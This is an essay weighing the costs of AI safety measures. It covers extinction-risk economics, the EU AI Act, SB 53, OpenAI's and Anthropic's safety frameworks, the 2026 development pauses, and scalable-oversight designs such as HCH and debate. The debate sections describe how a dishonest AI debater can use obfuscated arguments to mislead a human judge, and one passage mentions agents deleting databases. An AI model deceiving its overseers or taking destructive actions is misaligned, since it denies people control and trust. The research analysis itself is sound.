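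By using these ranges, Jones partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the case for spending something doesn't depend on one exact probability. But he had to choose the ranges too, and someone who thinks the risk is almost certainly below 0.1% would choose a different range and mostly get a recommended spending of zero. Jones's 1% is low compared with a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though agreement among researchers doesn't make such an estimate reliable.

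The weaker part of the model is its assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the rough calculation, raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01%. At the best share in the full model, the same increase lowers it by about 0.28%, which is the main reason the recommended spending rises from 1.8% of GDP to 15.8%. Nobody has measured how much $4.6 trillion of safety work would reduce the chance of extinction, or whether there are enough capable people to do it. The model is good evidence that a small risk of extinction could justify very large spending if the spending works, but it is not a reliable basis for setting a particular budget.

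A break-even test can't show which measures to buy. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $200 million measure would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 17 million. Nobody could show whether a measure lowers the risk by that much, so a useless measure could pass as easily as a good one. With losses this large, comparing measures with one another is more informative than asking whether each one breaks even.

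Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. They don't rely on longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, a policy that democratic governments could not adopt.

Jones also notes that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. After writing the paper, he took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics. Anthropic might benefit from public money for safety research and would probably pay some of the tax.

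### What a delay gives up

Jones assumes that AI arrives regardless of how much society spends on safety. But many safety measures delay AI, and the benefits people miss in the meantime are part of the cost. If the $200 million monitoring system delays a product and customers lose $500 million in benefits, the total cost is $700 million. To break even, the system must then reduce the probability of a $10 billion loss by 7 percentage points instead of 2.

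HSE counts costs more narrowly. It includes only costs to the company that has to act, and if a delay merely postpones production, it counts little more than the interest lost during the delay. Under these rules, a developer that launched a model a month late could not count the whole month's revenue or its customers' lost benefits as costs. This approach is reasonable for a guard on a factory machine, but it would be harder to defend if the delayed product were a medicine that could save lives.

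The benefits of AI as a whole might be enormous. Platypus Economics describes a bet, based on an earlier paper by Jones, in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that humanity had died out. The bet is worth taking under log utility, a common assumption that every 10% rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, but not if extra wealth eventually stops improving people's lives much. If AI also cures diseases, though, even people who care little about extra wealth might accept a fairly large risk in return for longer lives.

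Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that additional wealth matters less than under log utility. In their main scenario, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They also estimate that if nobody can stop AI development, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. However, this estimate assumes that the payment would remove the danger completely, which no known measure can do.

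Society could pause AI deployment to work on safety, instead of choosing between developing AI now and giving it up forever. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds this option, as well as the possibility of economic growth from other sources. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a new system would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible $1 trillion loss. Deploying it now is worth $20 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion on average. Now suppose a year of testing would cost $2 billion in lost benefits but would show for certain whether the system was dangerous. Testing first is worth $17.8 billion on average, because the developer would have a 99% chance of collecting $18 billion and would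 otherwise cancel the launch. Testing would still be worthwhile if it caught only a quarter of dangerous systems. But if the developer could repair the damage for $50 billion, deploying now would be worth $19.5 billion, more than testing first. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show more generally that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology when its harms are irreversible.

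This reasoning favours measures that keep a choice open, such as running a new agent for a few customers first. It doesn't justify a pause in which nobody learns anything, since the developer would face the same risk a year later with less to gain.

### The EU's price for human oversight

The European Commission's proposed AI Act would require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that this oversight would cost the organisation using a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one person's working time.

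The Commission estimated how long each task would take and multiplied that by a typical wage in the information and communication industry. A tenth of a working week is about four hours, which might be enough to review the decisions of a small recruitment tool. In the hypothetical service with a million actions a day, a person reviewing one action a minute would cover 240 of the week's 7 million actions in four hours. The Commission's figure was for an average AI system of the time, which cost about €170,000 to develop, so it doesn't show what supervising a busy AI agent would cost.

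The Commission estimated that the rules would cost suppliers €6,000 to €7,000 per system, and €100 million to €500 million across the EU in 2025. These figures also leave out human oversight, because the user pays for it, not the supplier. Including it would roughly double the first-year cost per system, and the user would have to pay for it again every year after that.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study behind the European Commission's figures, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) how its critics had probably reached that total. The study had estimated a maximum cost of about €30,000 for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment. The critics seem to have applied that 17% to all AI investment from 2021 to 2025,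 which totals €182 billion on the higher of the Commission's two market forecasts. The result is about €31 billion.

CEPS objected that the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total. That alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. It also objected that the 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already. Most companies would check that a product was accurate without a law telling them to, so that work isn't a cost of the Act. The Commission similarly argued that without the Act, member states would probably pass their own rules, which could cost companies as much or more.

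Some of the critics' objections were reasonable. According to CEPS, a quality management system, the set of procedures that the Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to have, could cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a news story by Khari Johnson in Wired, reports that the Commission left this cost out because most AI companies already had such a system. A medical device maker may already have one, but a start-up that doesn't could pay more for it than for developing its product. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment in 2022, partly because he thought the Act's broad definition would make far more than 10% of systems high-risk.

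The dispute continued after the Act became law. In March 2026 Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, attacked the Act in an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the burden on businesses and public authorities has been heavier than expected. It attributes this to missing standards and guidance and to delays in appointing the responsible authorities. An estimate based on hours and wages does not account for these problems.

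Almost all of this argument was about cost. The €5,000 to €8,000 buys a tenth of a person's time. Without an estimate of how many harmful decisions that person would catch, the figure can't show whether oversight passes the basic test. For some harms, the Commission didn't try to apply that test. It acknowledged that a recruitment program might be profitable only if its maker didn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women, but wrote that the right to equal treatment should then prevail over the lost business.

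## When do laws and companies accept cost as a reason not to act?

Many safety rules let a developer leave out a measure that isn't "feasible", "practicable" or "proportionate", and people use those words to make several different objections.

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

Some measures are technically impossible, whatever the budget. For example, nobody can build a classifier that is certain to stop every future jailbreak.

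Other measures exist but are unaffordable. Suppose the invented service with a million daily actions earns $400 million a year and costs $300 million to run. Having a person review every action would add about $180 million to its yearly costs, turning a profit of $100 million into a loss of about $80 million.

The company might be unable to afford the review only while its rivals don't pay for it too. If it raised its prices alone, many of its customers would go to a cheaper rival. If every competitor had to review its agents' actions, the company could raise its prices by 20%, earn $480 million and break even, as long as its customers stayed.

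A measure can also be affordable but not ready in time. The company may have the money for 2,080 reviewers but need six months to hire and train them, when it plans to launch in two.

| Objection | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Technically impossible | Research |
| Unaffordable | More money or a cheaper version |
| Unaffordable while rivals don't pay | A rule or agreement that covers the rivals |
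| Not ready in time | A delay |

A company that calls a measure infeasible often doesn't make clear what it objects to. If the problem is that review would delay the launch by four months, the company should compare the harm the reviewers would prevent with what it would lose from the delay.

### The wording of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required suppliers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible. The final text, on the Commission's *Article 9* page, requires this only "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

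Neither version mentions money. Read literally, the final version excuses only what is technically impossible, so cost would not be a reason to skip human review of every action, which is technically feasible. British safety law is less strict, because it lets an employer reject a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

In practice, suppliers can also argue about whether a design is "adequate" or a risk "acceptable". For risks they can't eliminate, Article 9 requires further controls only "where appropriate". The Act's general purpose also helps them. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes the Commission's aim of regulating without "disproportionately increasing the cost of placing AI solutions on the market". A supplier is therefore more likely to win an argument about cost by calling a measure disproportionate than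 by calling it infeasible.

Article 14 requires human oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. A company could reasonably give a tool that sorts job applications less oversight than one that helps diagnose cancer. With one exception, the article doesn't specify how many reviewers or hours a system needs.

The exception is remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This doubles the cost of review. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% of them. The real figure would probably be higher, because a close lookalike can fool both reviewers. The second check also loses some true matches. If each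 reviewer independently confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces can't exempt themselves, but legislatures can exempt them, even though a false match in this work could lead to a wrongful arrest or deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. It did so mainly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Courts have not yet had to decide whether a very expensive measure counts as "technically feasible".

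Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a separate code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, riskier models need deeper risk assessments and more detailed paperwork. Smaller companies get simpler ways to comply. A large developer can therefore use the code to argue for less scrutiny because its model isn't very dangerous, but not because scrutiny is expensive.

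### California lets developers write their own rules

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding duties with the voluntary guidance that the United States has mostly preferred. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, falls between the two. Its main duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the computing used for GPT-3. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

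The law lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and sets no maximum level of risk or minimum level of spending. The developer can change these choices if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The revenue threshold is also a judgement about cost, because it spares smaller companies the expense of complying even when their models are just as capable.

The penalty for breaking the law is up to $1 million per violation. A company that cared only about money would pay that rather than spend $180 million a year on reviewers it had promised to hire, unless the violations added up or the publicity drove customers away. It would save even more by not promising to hire them.

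### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. It covers models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, such as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, also needs them during development.

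If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

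The reasoning is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 20%. If the two models are equally capable, a determined attacker will use the rival's. The requirement that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would, by itself, let it drop from 95% to 21%. The requirement not to raise the overall risk protects more, but it depends on OpenAI's own prediction of what attackers would do.

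Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Her paraphrase omits the clause's fairly demanding conditions, but she is right that it makes the safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI can also use the clause without outside approval.

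Cost also affects the framework in less obvious ways. The internal group that advises on safeguards is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards usually takes much less time than implementing them, though the framework separately requires enough protection during development to minimise the risk.

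### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It expected that stronger protections might be impossible without help from others, and gave the example of securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection against theft. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority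 operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

SL5 was therefore technically impossible in 2024, and no amount of spending by a single company would have been enough. But Anthropic also moved measures below that level onto a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks all leading developers should do:

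| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams can't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons | Extend its current protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make a similar case for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
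| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and pursue ambitious security research | Make a similar case for the strongest states and for the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation in the first row by itself. For the last row, it writes that it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone, though its plans are still substantial. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one related goal was to build an internal system that matched all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this, but it finished the system in October, nearly three months ahead of schedule.

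Anthropic's main argument for the split is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that a safety measure costs a company more when its rivals don't adopt it, because the company loses customers and falls behind. The second is that the measure also does less good, which is true of only some dangers. A spy who wants any leading model will try to rob the least secure company, so better security at one developer may hardly reduce the chance of a theft. But if two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, they will cause two per century on average. If one halves its risk, the total falls to 1.5, even if the other does nothing.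 Stopping a company's own agents from deleting databases is likewise just as useful when rivals don't do it, even if competition makes it expensive.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay development, but they depend on where its competitors stand. If it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a clearly better measure that would cost Anthropic no more, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay development.

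None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous kind of race. Even in other circumstances, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, described that pledge as one that "never has to be kept".

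The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to privately use its rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If the company judges that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must publish its comparison with those competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

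Another reason Anthropic gave for the February rewrite was that the evidence arrived too late. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Delaying the next model would solve that problem, and would also let competitors gain on Anthropic.

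### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always rule out expensive safety measures. Two leading developers paused their work in 2026, OpenAI in August and Anthropic in the autumn.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. When OpenAI moved its paused Astra work to more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

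OpenAI chose not to charge customers for the new monitoring. According to The Next Web, the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors are paying for the monitoring for now. A company with less patient investors might not have been able to do the same. OpenAI was also giving up some future progress while protecting its current sales. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

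Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that it didn't need to slow down, citing a 186-page report on its safeguards. By the end of November it had changed course. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

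Anthropic has committed staff as well as time to this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

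Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

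It isn't certain that Anthropic accepted a heavy loss. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't be able to check when training starts. The company also released new versions of two of its leading models on November 9, so the delay didn't stop it from selling improved products. But in October it had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks to the business. A false statement to them could have had legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

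Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed. The rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day. There is clearer evidence of commercial loss from earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

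These cases disprove the strongest version of the claim about competition, but they are compatible with a weaker one, that competition limits how much a company will do for safety. The delays lasted weeks or months, both companies kept selling their existing models, and both decided for themselves when it was safe to continue.

### What changed the companies' minds

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The order of events suggests that the two concerns led to different measures. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the incident. It started requiring monitoring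 of all Astra's work with tools after August 7, when it concluded that the model might be Critical.

The evidence about Astra also made OpenAI's existing framework relevant, because it required a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue where the work met its new security requirements. That fits the framework if those requirements count as the safeguards it had to specify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

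OpenAI could technically have monitored nearly everything before July, and it has not suggested that doing so has since become cheaper. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and the incident began in work it had left unmonitored. OpenAI seems to have raised its estimate of the harm that full monitoring would prevent. It then accepted an estimated overhead of about 20%, even though it was losing money.

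Anthropic's change of mind is harder to explain. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In November it activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But it had told investors about the delay by October 26, so the activation probably didn't cause the delay. Anthropic's models were becoming more capable, public pressure had been growing for months, OpenAI had already paused, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these might have made a delay more attractive, but the company's statements aren't enough to show which did.

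Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that a developer should slow down for as long as it takes to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay works this way, since January is only the earliest date. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but expected that how long it lasts and how strong it is would depend partly on market pressure.

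That pressure could grow as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Rodriguez argues that a one-month pause now puts a company about a month behind, but that a rival with fully automated research could make several months' progress in the same time. If the rival's research runs k times as fast as today's, a pause of T months costs the company

ground lost = k × T

measured in months of progress at today's speed. With k = 3, a six-week pause would cost four and a half months, more than the usual gap between leading American developers. Rodriguez concludes that the rules have to cover every company at once.

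Amodei agrees that developers need common rules, but calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Developers are technically able to stop training models, but his first objection is that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, which is another argument about rivals. He also doesn't want to give up AI's benefits, and believes it can be built safely.

Amodei's more limited proposals show how much competition affects what a company will do alone. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic has agreed to wait without a law.

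## What can safety designs that ignore cost tell us?

Companies and lawmakers usually ask whether they can afford an existing safety measure. Some researchers instead start by describing a measure that would work if computing power, human time or human skill were unlimited, then look for a practical version. An idealised design can show that a problem has a solution, but it can also mislead, because the practical version may lose the property that made the original safe.

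### A person who can consult endless copies of themselves

Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people can't easily judge, has produced several idealised designs. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. The design is called HCH, a recursive acronym for the paper's title. The hope is that many small pieces of careful thought would add up to an answer that Hugh could never reach alone but would still endorse.

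To put a price on this, the copying has to stop somewhere. If each person asks b questions of other people, and there are d levels of people below Hugh, the number of people involved is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With ten questions each and six levels, the design needs 1,111,111 people. If each of them works for an hour at $30, a single answer costs about $33 million, and a seventh level would raise this to $333 million. The obstacle is the amount of labour, since the work could be finished in a day if everyone on the same level worked at once.

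Nobody plans to hire these people, because a model could be trained to replace them. In a method called iterated distillation and amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts them to the model, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a "baseline human judgement". Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, and the finished model answers the question directly, in place of a million people.

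The saving is enormous, but a trained model only approximates the people it imitates, and its mistakes can build up. Suppose it makes a mistake in one answer in 1,000, and any mistake spoils every answer that depends on it. With ten questions each, the final answer is wrong 1.1% of the time with one level of copies, 10.5% with two and 67% with three. Hugh might notice some mistakes, or ask the same question in several ways. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

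Christiano did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the models inside them, and suspected that a version based on predicting Hugh's answers would be less capable. He also saw a conflict between safety and ability, because a cautious Hugh is more likely to get answers that reflect his own interests but will get less done.

Removing the limit on copies also creates a problem. In a comment on the essay, a reader called cousin_it pointed out that many different machines might fit the definition of HCH, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, then any machine's answer will match what Hugh would say. A limited version avoids this because the people at the bottom of the tree have to answer on their own.

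### Debate with unlimited computing

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. The judge has to examine only the line of argument that the debaters end up disputing, rather than every argument that bears on the question.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, her total for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to a half with a wrong total. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge settles a question about roughly 10³⁰ numbers with some subtraction and one quick test.

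But Bob can reliably point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count, and an honest Alice needs to know it too. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. When n goes from 100 to 200, the judge's work only doubles, but the time needed to find the count rises from about one second to about 40 million years on a machine that does a million billion steps a second.

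Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to reach that standard. They also assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said this would have to be tested for each use.

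A more recent result makes the judge's job look easier still. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits (single yes-or-no values) a judge has to read. To check a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

When two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a computation of a billion steps, the judge has to read only 33 bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong, and the judge compares that result with the two values that went into it. But Alice still has to write down a billion results, and the design assumes that both debaters are all-powerful. Bits are also a poor measure of human time, since a person may need an hour to understand one disputed claim.

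*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happens when the debaters have limits. They had people debate physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range in two and the honest one has to guess each time, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

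A judge might learn to distrust arguments about factors, but Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. To the judge, these looked much like long, complicated honest arguments. In both cases, one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show a judge that an enormous argument was sound by guiding the judge through small parts of it. They later called this hope "overly optimistic". A judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify with its own computing power. They thought the problem might limit amplification as well.

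### Cheaper debates and their conditions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. One debater writes out its whole reasoning, the other points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If people always gave the same verdict on a given step, the judge would need at most one human judgement, however long the reasoning was. An honest debater does only slightly more computing than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

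This removes the most unrealistic cost, but only if Alice can write her reasoning in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical, because a model may use shortcuts it learned in training, and spelling them out for a person could make the reasoning far longer. If the written version takes the square of the number of steps the model uses, 10,000 steps become 100 million.

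The debaters also have to predict accurately how people would judge each step. People's judgements vary, so Alice gives a probability that a person would agree with a step. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. In this version, the final answer must not be too sensitive to small shifts in opinion, and the researchers measure that sensitivity with a number K. If K is 2, shifting opinion on every step by one percentage point can change the probability of a final "yes" by at most two points.

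The number of human judgements in their proof is

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

When K is 1, this is about 20 million judgements. Computer scientists call such a number "constant" because it doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. At 50 cents per judgement, the price of a one-minute review in the invented service, settling one disputed step would cost $10 million. The proof guarantees only that the correct side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising that to 99% by majority vote would take about 130 debates.

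These figures come from a proof that some fixed number of judgements is enough, and nobody recommends them for practical use. A real debate might work well with a hundred judgements, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee its result.

The number of judgements required also rises with the square of K, which is a problem for the paper's motivating example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to train a model to draft laws and contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. If a contract is sound only when all 1,000 of its clauses are sound, K can be close to 1,000, and the proof would require 20 trillion judgements, which is far more work than reading the contract.

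*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate to address the mistake that neither side can find. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims to examine further, and she gains points only if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.

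Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a mistake the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

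An honest Alice can still win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies show that a drug works. Even if up to a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, the majority would not change. An argument that fails when any one of ten claims is false is much less stable, and Bob can defeat it by doubting each claim a little. If Alice has no stable argument, she will lose even when she is right. Rejecting a true conclusion is safer than accepting a false one, but the developer loses some correct answers, which is a performance tax.

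Bob also needs extra computing to make good estimates. The researchers' upper bound includes the term

q × 2^(3q)

where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. Going from two claims to ten multiplies this term by about 84 million. Bob may need much less than the upper bound, but the guarantee is affordable only when Alice splits her claim into very few parts.

Three of the paper's current authors have already corrected the guarantee once. They found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the way that version defined stability.

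*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether a developer can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and shows that a single AI system can sometimes prove its work to a much weaker checker. One of its methods requires the conclusion to stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong, so the checker only has to look for widespread errors. If more than 1% of the judgements are wrong, for instance, a random sample of 500 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

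Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, the checker has to examine them all.

If people's verdicts vary at all, these cheaper methods work best on arguments in which a few mistakes don't matter. They suit a question such as whether most studies support a drug, but are much less suitable for deciding whether a million lines of code contain one line that gives an attacker access.

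### Proving that software is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on mathematical proof instead of a judge. A guaranteed safe system needs a safety specification, which defines what the system must not do, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything else.

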